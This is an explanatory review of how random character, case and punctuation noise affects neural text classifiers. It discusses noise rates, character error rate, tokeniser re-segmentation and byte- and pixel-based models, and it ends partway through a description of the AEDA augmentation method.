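# Light and heavy character noise in neural text classification

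## How text classifiers read, and how characters are corrupted

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed set to a text, which may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort news stories by topic or decide whether a film review is favourable. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, distinguish classification from translation, which produces text, and from tagging, which labels each word separately.

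The text that classifiers receive often contains errors. People mistype, and scanning software misreads worn print, so letters go missing, double up or turn into other letters. Researchers also damage text on purpose, to test how much damage a classifier can tolerate or to train it on the damaged text.

### Training and testing

A developer trains a classifier on texts paired with their correct labels. For each text, the program computes a score for every possible label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the correct label scores slightly higher next time. Many recent classifiers start from a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a huge body of unlabelled text, so the developer only has to train it further on the labelled examples.

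After training, the developer tests the classifier on texts held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these texts that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test text without added noise, and noisy accuracy is accuracy on test text with it. Clean accuracy measures generalisation, which is performance on new text of the same kind as the training text. Robustness is how much of its clean accuracy a classifier keeps when its input is noisy.

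Researchers often express robustness as retention, the score under noise divided by the score on clean text. A classifier that falls from 90% to 72% accuracy has a retention of 0.80, and one that falls from 80% to 72% has a retention of 0.90, even though both are equally accurate on noisy text. Chance accuracy also keeps retention above zero. With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time, so a classifier with 90% clean accuracy still has a retention of about 0.56 when noise has removed all the information it could use.

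Accuracy also misleads when one label is rare. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of texts given a label that belong to it with the share of texts belonging to that label that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (Repushko and Chepel, 2026) classifies texts on Greek papyri as literary or documentary, and only 3.4% of its test texts are literary. A program that labelled every text "documentary" would be right more than 96% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.491.

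### Four units a classifier may read

Before a classifier can process text, a program must split the text into units and convert them into numbers. The choice of unit largely determines how a wrong letter changes the classifier's input.

The oldest choice for the unit of input is the whole word. The classifier has a fixed vocabulary with a separate entry for each word. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the number of distinct words in a body of text grows a little faster than the square root of its length and never levels off, so new text will keep containing words that are missing from any fixed vocabulary. Most misspellings are missing too, so a word-based classifier treats "clver" as unrelated to "clever".

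Most current language models read subword tokens. A program called a tokeniser splits the text using a vocabulary built from statistics of letter sequences, so a common word usually stays whole and a rare one is split into several pieces. No word is then entirely unknown, but a single wrong letter can change where the splits fall, which is called re-segmentation.

A classifier may also read single characters, or the bytes that encode them. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while the ñ in "Señor" takes more. With these units, a substituted letter changes only one item in the sequence.

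Finally, a classifier may count short letter sequences, called character n-grams, and ignore any longer-range order. The three-letter sequences in "clever" are cle, lev, eve and ver. A simple statistical model then gives each sequence a weight for or against each label and adds up the weights. This method is old and needs little computation, but it can still outperform neural networks. Repushko and Chepel trained an n-gram classifier, a character-reading network and a byte-reading network on the same clean papyrus texts, and the n-gram classifier was the best of the three at recognising the document type of clean test texts.

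### The noise procedure

Character noise means random changes to single characters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a basic procedure for adding this noise to test classifiers designed to detect signs of stress in social media posts.

1. Fix a noise rate *p* between 0 and 1.
2. Go to the next character of the text and draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is *p* or more, copy the character as it stands.
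4. If the number is below *p*, pick one operation at random (deletion, insertion, substitution or swap) and apply it there.
5. Return to step 2 until the text ends.

Ruan and colleagues compared several classifiers with *p* at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and also tested their own classifier at 50%. They chose the letters they inserted or substituted from neighbouring keys, to mimic a slipping finger. Other researchers choose these letters from the whole alphabet.

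The menu of operations also varies. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, added letter repetition and changes of case, and their deletions and insertions never touched the first or last letter of a word. Changes of punctuation belong on the menu too. Here is one sentence under each of the main operations:

| Operation | Result |
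|---|---|
| None | A warm, clever film with a superb score. |
| Deletion | A warm, clver film with a superb score. |
| Insertion | A warm, clevwer film with a superb score. |
| Substitution | A warm, clecer film with a superb score. |
| Swap | A warm, celver film with a superb score. |
| Change of case | A warm, cleVer film with a superb score. |
| Change of punctuation | A warm clever film with a superb score. |

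The sentence has 40 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, so rates of 5%, 20% and 40% correspond to 2, 8 and 16 changes. One possible outcome at each rate, using deletions, insertions and substitutions only:

| Rate per character | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | A warm, clver film with a superb svore. |
| 20% | A warn, clevrer filwith a suprrb scprw, |
| 40% | S wzr. cpecetgikm wuth aduoerv scire. |

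At 5% noise, the label is still obvious. At 20%, most readers would probably still see praise, although "warm" has become "warn". At 40%, the words that expressed praise are gone.

Because the procedure is random, *p* sets only the average share of characters changed. At *p* = 5%, this sentence has about a 13% chance of having no edits. Repushko and Chepel removed that uncertainty by calculating the number of edits in advance and dividing them among the texts in proportion to length. Even then, a short text cannot receive exactly 5%. A 12-letter fragment got one edit (8.3%), and an 8-letter fragment got none.

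### Where the noise goes, and who chooses it

Noise can enter the training text or the test text, and the two experiments measure different things. Training a classifier on clean text and corrupting only the test text measures robustness. Ruan and colleagues did this, as did Repushko and Chepel. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the same design for a classifier of biomedical abstracts, with errors that imitate faulty scanning.

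Researchers corrupt training text to change the classifier. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples while keeping their labels. It assumes that the alteration is label-preserving, meaning that the correct label stays the same. A very small change can break this assumption, such as a stray "not" in a sentence whose sentiment the classifier has to judge, an example given by Bayer and colleagues. After training on noisy text, researchers can test the classifier on clean or noisy text, and a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on the other.

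Random noise also differs from changes chosen to cause an error. Bayer and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work by Ebrahimi and co-authors, in which a classifier labelled a news sentence about the Soweto township's birthday "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. One character out of 98 is a noise rate of about 1%. But the attackers had used the classifier to find a letter whose change would raise its error, and a random draw would seldom have picked both that letter and that replacement. A chosen change approximates the worst effect one character can have on a particular classifier, whereas random noise shows the average effect. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) distinguishes the two for a related reason: an attack is built against one model, so models differ by design in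 their response to it.

### Why reported rates do not compare

A noise rate of 10% means little without its unit, and papers use different units. Ruan and colleagues use characters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, use words: their program multiplies the rate by the number of words and inserts that many typos, favouring longer words. Moradi and colleagues count changes per text, from one to four. One change is a lot for a ten-word sentence and very little for a long abstract, and a single change of case may capitalise an entire word. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) sets its rate as a share of the tokeniser's tokens, so the same nominal rate can affect different numbers of words in two models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, the error probability is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number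 of letters in the token, which gives 7.5% for four letters and 5% for nine.

Rates per character and per word can be converted into each other, roughly. If noise alters each character independently with probability *p*, a given letter escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *L* letters of a word escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*L*. The chance that noise hits the word at least once is therefore

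1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

| Rate per character | Words of 3 letters | Words of 5 letters | Words of 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

Even a modest-sounding rate of character errors corrupts a large share of words, especially long ones, which tend to carry more of the content. Longer letter sequences are also more likely to contain an error. Repushko and Chepel point out that scattered errors at a 20% rate leave about half of all three-letter sequences intact, and a third of five-letter ones.

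Converting typos per word to typos per letter can reverse which of two studies appears to use heavier noise. Zhao and colleagues went up to a typo rate of 70%, which seems much heavier than the 25% maximum in Ruan and colleagues' comparison of classifiers. With five-letter words, however, 70 typos per hundred words come to about 14 per hundred letters, slightly less than that comparison's middle setting of 15%. Tao and colleagues found that, even at the same nominal rate, altering characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did.

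The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors aren't. *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (Tanner, Muñoz and Ros, 2009) gives the example of a page of 1,000 five-letter words on which scanning software reads 90% of the characters correctly. The 500 wrong characters could be spread over 500 words or confined to 100, so between 50% and 90% of the words are correct. If the errors were independent, 59% of the words would be correct.

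They then measured the British Library's nineteenth-century newspapers, where the software had read 83.6% of characters and 78% of words correctly. The formula predicts that only 41% of five-letter words would be read correctly. Some of the gap probably comes from averaging good pages with bad ones, but much of it must come from errors clustering in the same words. Repushko and Chepel likewise found that a real handwriting recogniser's errors come in runs and leave more of the text intact than scattered errors do. Evenly scattered artificial noise is therefore harsher than real scanning errors at the same rate.

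### Edit distance and character error rate

One way to avoid the confusion over units is to compare the noisy text with the clean text, regardless of how the noise got in. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) uses the example of "string" and "align". Turning the first into the second takes at least five edits: deleting the s, replacing t with a, replacing r with l, deleting the n, and inserting an n at the end.

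The character error rate (CER) divides this distance by the length of the clean text:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / (characters in the clean text).

The character error rate for "string" and "align" is 5/6, or 83%. The word error rate is calculated the same way, but with words instead of characters. Either rate can exceed 100%, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) notes, because extra characters or words count as errors but don't change the length of the clean text.

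CER does not always match the noise rate that produced it. The noise program turns "clever" into "celver" with one swap, but the edit distance is two, so the word's CER is 33%. An insertion next to a deletion may count as a single substitution. Repushko and Chepel avoided these mismatches by never editing adjacent letters and checking that each text's edit distance equalled the number of edits made.

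Two CERs are not always comparable either. Repushko and Chepel remove case, punctuation and spaces before they count errors, so a text whose only errors are in capitalization would have a CER of zero. *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports a version of the word error rate that counts each wrong capital and each missing comma as an error. Software tools can also count characters differently, since a computer may store Å as one code or as an A followed by a ring. Moe and Roald conclude that rates from different tools cannot be compared directly unless these choices are reported.

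Two texts with the same CER can also differ in how much they mislead a reader. A reader can see that "clecer" is an error but may miss "warn" in place of "warm". *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) counts how often a wrong letter turns a word into another real word. When general-purpose models that take images as well as text transcribed English handwriting, 57% of their letter errors did this, against 14% expected by chance. Random noise produces fewer of these real-word errors than such a model does at the same CER.

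### Light noise and strong noise

In *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018), Claude Coulombe asked how much character noise can be added to a text. He was looking for cheap ways to enlarge small training sets. Image researchers had long done this by slightly shifting or rotating their pictures. Text has no obvious counterpart to a slight rotation, but Coulombe thought that weak character noise (letters changed, added or removed, case and punctuation altered) came closest to a continuous change.

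He required any such transformation to preserve the meaning or, for a classifier, the label. He used handwriting as an example, since mirroring a picture is usually harmless but turns a handwritten "b" into a "d". His two rules for noise were that light textual noise preserves the meaning and strong textual noise does not.

The rules are close to definitions because they give no rate at which light noise becomes strong. Coulombe wrote that they raised the question of "the frontier between light noise and chaos", and suggested varying the amount and kind of noise and observing the results. His own experiment instead tested whether augmentation helps at all in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Coulombe (2020) wrote that the main limitation of his thesis, *Techniques d'amplification des données textuelles pour l'apprentissage profond*, was that he had tested only this one task.

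Coulombe's condition also conflates preserving a text's meaning with preserving its label. A football report with half its words destroyed loses much of its meaning but is still plainly about sport. A text can also keep nearly all its letters and lose its label, if the noise falls on the one word that decides it. Bayer and colleagues relay a term that makes the question easier to measure, "safety", which is the probability that a transformation keeps the correct label. For character noise, safety should fall as the rate rises, at a speed that depends on the task and the reader. Coulombe's frontier would then be a range of noise rates instead of a single point.

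## What one wrong character does inside a classifier

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) ran the word "doctor" and the typo "doctro" through several widely used tokenisers. The same pair shows what a typo does to classifiers that take other units as input.

### One typo in five kinds of input

A classifier with a word vocabulary stores a vector (a row of numbers) for each word it knows. "Doctro" is almost certainly not in the vocabulary, so the classifier uses the one vector it has for all unknown words. It makes no use of the first four letters, even though they are correct. The typo has the same effect as blanking out the word, while the words on either side keep their own vectors.

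A subword tokeniser avoids the catch-all vector, but its response to a typo is harder to predict. Many tokenisers use a method called byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, the method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokeniser then applies the same merges to new text, and a misplaced letter blocks some of them. The word falls into whatever shorter pieces the vocabulary happens to contain. Altıntaş and colleagues list these outputs, among others:

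| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct + ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Each token has its own vector. In training, the classifier learned how the vector for "doctor" relates to the label. With the typo, it instead receives the vectors for "doct" and "ro", which it learned from other words. Comma's tokeniser splits even the correct spelling into two pieces, but the typo replaces both. With most of the other tokenisers, the extra pieces also move every later token one or two places further along.

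The fragments can themselves be misleading words. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "youneg", a typo for "young" that splits into "you" and "neg". Other fragments are so rare that a model has had little chance to learn what they mean. *LiteToken* (2026) uses the example of "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and "sembly". In the language model Qwen-3-8B, removing such rarely used tokens from the vocabulary cut the loss caused by misspelt questions from 1.78% to 0.82%. Rare fragments therefore explain part of the harm, although the harm was small to begin with.

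A classifier that counts letter sequences loses only the sequences that include the error. The three-letter sequences in "doctor" are doc, oct, cto and tor, and those in "doctro" are doc, oct, ctr and tro, so half of them stay the same. Substituting a single letter changes at most three of these sequences, however long the word is.

When the units are characters or bytes, the swap changes two of the six in the word. Inserting or deleting a letter moves everything after it by one place, but the other letters don't change and almost all keep their neighbours.

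Finally, a pixel-based model draws the text as an image, cuts it into small patches and reads them in order. The typo slightly changes the patches that contain the wrong letters. An extra letter would also push the rest of the line to the right.

### How many tokens one typo changes

Tao and colleagues measured this disturbance with edit distance, counted in tokens instead of characters. Changing "doctor" to "doctro" takes two token edits with GPT-2's tokeniser, because "doct" replaces "doctor" and "ro" is added, and three with Llama 3.2's. Across five tokenisers, they found that one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

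A damaged word disturbs the token sequence perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as a deleted one. The difference is 6 to 10 times when both kinds of noise have the same nominal rate: altering 10% of the characters caused 66 to 86 token edits per hundred tokens of clean text, and deleting 10% of the words caused 9 to 11. Much of that difference arises because altering 10% of the characters damages about 41 words in a hundred, if they have five letters, while deleting 10% of the words affects only 10.

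The number of pieces also depends on the tokeniser, so models should differ more in how they respond to typos than to missing words. Tao and colleagues checked this on nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. At each noise level, they calculated each model's score as a share of its score on clean text, then divided the standard deviation of those shares by their mean. Averaged over all noise levels, this spread was 14.2% under character noise and 2.2% under word deletion.

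Among models with the same tokeniser, the spread between models under character noise fell to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Such models often share other features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the tokeniser. A stronger test kept the models and the share of altered characters fixed, and changed only how tightly the alterations were clustered. When the alterations were scattered single characters, there were 0.73 token edits per token and the spread between models was 14.3%. With runs of 12 characters, these figures fell to 0.36 and 5.6%. Real scanning errors also come in clusters, so they should break fewer tokens than scattered noise at the same rate.

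### The decay curve

To compare models over the whole range of noise, Tao and colleagues fitted one formula to each model's scores:

score at noise rate *p* / clean score = *A* e^(−*kp*) + (1 − *A*).

Here *p* is the share of characters or words altered, *k* is the decay rate, and 1 − *A* is the share of the score that no amount of noise removes. For all nine embedding models *A* was about 1, which reduces the right-hand side to e^(−*kp*). Each equal increase in *p* then removes the same fraction of the remaining score.

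Under word deletion, *k* was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model. Under character noise, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The score halves each time *p* grows by 0.693/*k*, which is 44 to 49% of the words but only 8 to 12% of the characters. The curve is approximate and somewhat underestimates scores at low rates. At 10% character noise, it predicts that the models keep 42 to 57% of their clean scores, while the measured range was 51 to 63%.

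These scores measure sentence similarity, not classification. The main test, STS-B, uses pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity. A model's score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the similarity of its vectors for each pair. Tao and colleagues used topic classification of news stories only as a secondary check on the embedding models, and they report results on it for word deletion but not for character noise.

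A similarity score changes whenever a vector moves, but a label changes only when the vector crosses a boundary between categories. In separate noise-training experiments, a small language model tuned on clean news stories labelled 67% of stories correctly, both without noise and with 10% of the characters altered. The rate at which similarity decays under character noise is therefore a poor guide to how fast classification accuracy falls.

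### Broken tokens and wrong letters

A typo harms a subword model by removing correct letters and by changing where the tokenizer splits the word. If the changed split causes most of the harm, a model that reads single characters should avoid most of it.

Tao and colleagues tested this by training CANINE, a character-reading model, with the same recipe as three subword models. With 10% of the characters altered, CANINE lost 30% of its sentence-similarity score, and the subword models lost 45 to 51%, or 47% on average. Under word deletion, all four lost 10 to 15%. So re-segmentation accounts for some of the damage, but not all of it, because CANINE has no subword tokens to break and its score still fell. Removing the tokeniser avoided a little over a third of the loss, though even that share is uncertain because CANINE also differs from the other models in its internal design.

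Tao and colleagues compared character edits and word edits that disturbed the token sequence equally, and the word edits moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. The number of changed tokens therefore does not fully explain how far the vector moves. The difference is probably because deleting a word removes its meaning, while the pieces of a misspelt word still carry some trace of the original.

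Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, instead changed how text was split but not how it was spelt. Across 20 benchmarks, language models that had been through instruction tuning (further training on following requests) kept up to 93.4% of their performance when correctly spelt text was split at random. They kept 90.8% when it was split into single letters. An unfamiliar split alone therefore does these models fairly little harm. But the tolerance came from the instruction tuning, so a classifier built on a model without that tuning may do worse.

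How a model handles wrong letters is less clear. Tsuji and colleagues asked language models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each one. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model still answered 86% correctly, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions answered 93% and 95% correctly.

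The researchers then looked for neurons (single values inside the network) that responded more strongly to typos than to clean text. To rule out neurons that merely respond to words being split in unusual places, they also compared the typos with correctly spelt words split into the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung". Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos cut the smallest model's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number at random made almost no difference.

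Besides any spelling correction, these neurons evidently do ordinary language processing, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge. Switching them off also cut accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, a larger drop.

A typo can also do harm without splitting a word into several tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is". Each word has its own token, yet the change led 6 of 14 language models to a wrong answer.

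### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Those 14 models allow a fairly direct comparison of tokenisers because they differed only in their tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues gave them the same design, with about a billion parameters each, and trained them on the same mix of texts. The main test used 40 easy multiple-choice questions, which native speakers of five languages altered in realistic ways. Choosing between fixed answers resembles classification, although the models had no training on labelled examples of the task.

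The models lost an average of 15% of their clean accuracy when English questions contained noise such as keyboard slips, scanning errors and missing letters or spaces. The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser lost the least, at 10%, and the one with the Aya tokeniser lost the most, at 19%. ByT5, which reads bytes, lost 14%, the same as the model with GPT-2's subword tokeniser. ByT5 did better on English spelling and grammar mistakes, losing 4% compared with an average of 11%.

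TokenMonster's result is surprising, because its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that having few ways to split the same word helps. Unlike many tokenisers, for instance, TokenMonster doesn't have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. But its model was also the least accurate on clean English questions, at 88% against an average of 95%.

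Small differences in this comparison mean little. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version from three sets of random starting values, it lost 9%, 9% and 14% on English noise. That range is more than half the gap between the best and worst tokenisers.

They conclude that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size does. This holds for their average over all kinds of alteration, including unusual fonts and scientific notation, but not for noise. With the same tokeniser, the loss on English noise fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 15% at 1 billion and 9% at 7 billion, so size made about as much difference as the choice of tokeniser. Twenty existing models, most trained for much longer, lost only 6% on average.

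### Reading characters or bytes instead

Several recent papers nevertheless report that byte-reading models withstand typos better. Their usual test is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right continuation of a short description from four options. The researchers drop or repeat characters, add spaces between them, or change their case.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, which reads bytes and learns to group them into larger units. All the byte-level models in its comparison were more robust to noise than a tokeniser-based model with matched data and computation, though none had special training on noisy text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also found that H-Net and a modified version of it did much better on noisy text than a Llama 3.2 model.

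*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes a byte-level model trained to imitate a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The byte-level model was more accurate than the original under several kinds of noise. It can't have copied that advantage from the original, so the switch from tokens to bytes probably helped.

Other byte-level models show no such advantage. Altıntaş and colleagues tested two existing families, BLT and Bolmo, which also group bytes into larger units. BLT lost 6% on English noise, the same as the average for the existing models. The smaller Bolmo model lost 23%, more than any of the 14 matched models, and the larger one lost 11%. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned groupings amount to another form of tokenisation and may have the same weaknesses. But H-Net also learns its groupings, so grouping can't be the whole explanation.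 The models also differ in training data, which makes the cause hard to identify.

Training may matter as much as the size of the pieces a model reads. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) describes a model that can read the same text in coarser or finer pieces and withstands typos better with the finer ones. A version trained on the same range of piece sizes, but without the mechanism for controlling them, gained just as much robustness to typos. The paper therefore attributes the robustness to training on different splits of the text.

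Text split into smaller units also takes more computation to process. In an example from *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a 200-token English sentence becomes a sequence of 1,000 bytes. In the experiment with 14 tokenisers, the same budget of about 100 billion tokens covered 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models consistently have difficulty matching subword models in training efficiency and performance on later tasks.

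Some designs try to reduce the computation that long character sequences require. CANINE shortens its character sequence internally, as *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) explains. *Kronecker Embeddings* keeps the subword tokeniser but builds each token's vector from the bytes in its spelling, so the sequence stays short and the model still receives some information about the letters.

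### Reading pictures of text

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, tested pixel-based models on two classification tasks. SST-2 involves classifying passages from film reviews as positive or negative, and MNLI involves determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained each classifier on 24,000 clean examples, then added typos to the test texts with Zhao and colleagues' program, which sets the typo rate per word. For five-letter words, the highest rate of 40% comes to about 8 typos per hundred letters.

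Their main comparison was between BERT, a subword model, and PIXEL, a pixel-based model whose original training text was broadly similar. At the highest typo rate, BERT's input grew by about 30% because so many words broke into extra tokens. PIXEL's input shrank by about 1%. The accuracies, in per cent, with RoBERTa as a second subword model, were:

| Task and model | Clean | 5% typos | 10% | 20% | 40% |
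|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Sentiment, PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Inference, BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| Inference, PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

PIXEL kept much more of its clean accuracy than BERT did. At a 40% typo rate, PIXEL lost 3.5% of that accuracy on sentiment and 7.2% on inference, while BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7%. But PIXEL's clean accuracy was so much lower that it beat BERT only once, on sentiment at the highest typo rate. It never beat RoBERTa, which, like BERT, uses subword tokens. On text full of typos, switching from BERT to RoBERTa would have improved accuracy more than switching to PIXEL.

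A useless classifier can also have high retention. A smaller pixel-based model kept about 99% of its clean accuracy on natural language inference at 40% typos, but its accuracy was only 36% with or without typos, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

Pixel-based models are also harder to train for a new task. Tang and colleagues trained BERT and PIXEL on the inference task ten times at each of six learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters). After ten passes through the data, BERT had learned the task in all 60 runs and PIXEL in 33 of 60. In a separate comparison with longer training, PIXEL typically needed 21 passes to reach its best accuracy and BERT needed 3. Three of the ten PIXEL runs in that comparison never rose much above chance.

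## Changes of case and punctuation

Typing "A warm, clever film with a superb score." in capitals changes 30 of its 40 characters, a character error rate of 75%. The sentence is still just as easy to read, whereas random letter errors at a rate of 40% made every word of praise in it unrecognizable. A few stray commas would also barely affect a reader. But most classifiers work with tokens, and a change of case can alter those as much as a misspelling does.

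### One word in different cases

A case-sensitive tokeniser treats "R" and "r" as two unrelated symbols. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, show how the Llama 3 tokeniser splits "running" when its capitals change. A lowercasing tokeniser converts the whole text to small letters first, so every version gives the same result. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, tested a third option, which writes the word in small letters and records its capitals in a separate code. If the last two vocabularies both contain "running", the outputs are:

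| Written form | Llama 3 | Lowercasing | With case codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | running | title-case code + running |
| RUNNING | RUN + NING | running | capitals code + running |
| RuNnInG | Ru + N + n + In + G | running | no code, so capitals stay in the word |

Researchers call language models with a lowercasing tokeniser "uncased". Case noise can't affect these models, because the tokeniser removes it before they process the text. But lowercasing also removes useful information, such as the difference between "US" and "us" or the emphasis in "NO". According to *UniCase* (2020), case-sensitive models have proved more suitable for most language tasks.

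Case codes preserve capitalisation while letting "Running" and "RUNNING" share a token. They work only for regular patterns, so a random capital, as in "cleVer", gets no code. Land and Meister combined the codes with a new way of marking word boundaries. Their models predicted English text less than 1% better than models with an ordinary tokeniser, but they did not test classification. TokenMonster also uses capitalisation codes, and it lost the least accuracy on noisy English in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison of tokenisers.

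Even with an ordinary case-sensitive tokeniser, capitals have one advantage over typos, because many capitalised words have tokens of their own. Land and Meister checked the 10,000 most frequent English words against the vocabulary of cl100k, an OpenAI tokeniser. The vocabulary has single tokens for 3,784 of them, in an average of 4.2 forms each out of a possible six (three patterns of capitals, each with or without a space in front). A model has to learn separate vectors for "the", "The" and "THE", with fewer training examples of the rarer forms. Still, those forms do appear in its training data, which is less likely for a random misspelling.

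### How case changes affect classifiers

In early tests, changing the case of one word did about as much harm as misspelling it. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, trained four language models on clean examples of several tasks, then altered one random word in each test text. For case noise, they switched the case of either the word's first letter or all its letters, so "octopus" might become "OCTOPUS". One task was TREC, which involves sorting short questions by the kind of answer they require. The scores, in per cent, were:

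| Model | Clean | Case change | Letter inserted | Letter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 78.5 |

The BERT model tested was the case-sensitive version; the uncased version would have lost nothing from the case changes. ELMo, which builds its representation of each word from characters, lost much less than the other three models. When Moradi and colleagues applied the same operation to an inference task with clinical notes, three medical language models lost 5 to 8 points.

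People handled altered text far better than the models did. Moradi and Samwald showed altered texts to 20 participants, who judged 94% of them understandable and unchanged in meaning. That figure covers misspellings, repeated words and changes of verb form as well as changes of case.

A single capitalised word may be especially misleading because it looks like a name or an abbreviation. If the whole text changes case, no word stands out. Dillitzer and colleagues converted entire multiple-choice questions to upper or lower case and gave them to seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, upper case changed a model's accuracy by −1.5 to +0.5 points, and lower case changed it by at most 0.4 points.

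They also changed the case of the correct answer alone, which is a hint rather than noise. Putting it in capitals raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro from 30% to 44%, while alternating capitals and small letters lowered accuracy to 20%. The broken tokens may have made the answer hard to understand, or the model may have avoided an option that looked odd. With everything except the correct answer in alternating case, accuracy was 28%, close to normal, even though the correct answer was then the only text in ordinary case.

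The accuracy of two models that reason at length before answering hardly changed, and Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning protects a model from these effects. But both models answered fewer than 4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly even in normal case, so their accuracy could hardly fall.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on classifying requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted, without training them on labelled examples. Among the 28 models with accuracy above 30% on unaltered text, lowercasing caused no measurable loss and removing punctuation had a negligible effect, while typos did the most harm. However, the requests came from the MASSIVE dataset, whose English requests are already mostly lowercase with little punctuation. The results are therefore weak evidence that models tolerate these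 changes, since neither one altered much of the text.

Capitals also mattered little to simpler classifiers in *Oldies but Goldies* (2025), which compared six methods based on letter sequences in Romanian texts. Lowercasing the texts changed macro-accuracy (accuracy averaged across labels) by at most 3.1 points, and the largest change was an improvement. The comparison indicates how much capitals reveal about the labels, but not how a classifier trained on normal text would respond to unexpected capitals.

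### AEDA: adding punctuation to training text

Punctuation noise has also been used for data augmentation. *AEDA* ("An Easier Data Augmentation"; Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) inserts random punctuation marks into training sentences without removing or reordering any words. The name refers to an earlier method, EDA (Easy Data Augmentation), which replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms, swaps words and deletes words.

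AEDA makes each altered copy of a sentence as follows:

1. Choose a random whole number between 1 and one third of the sentence's length in words.
2. Choose that many random positions in the sentence.
3. At each position, insert a mark chosen at random from the full stop, comma, semicolon, colon, question mark and exclamation mark.

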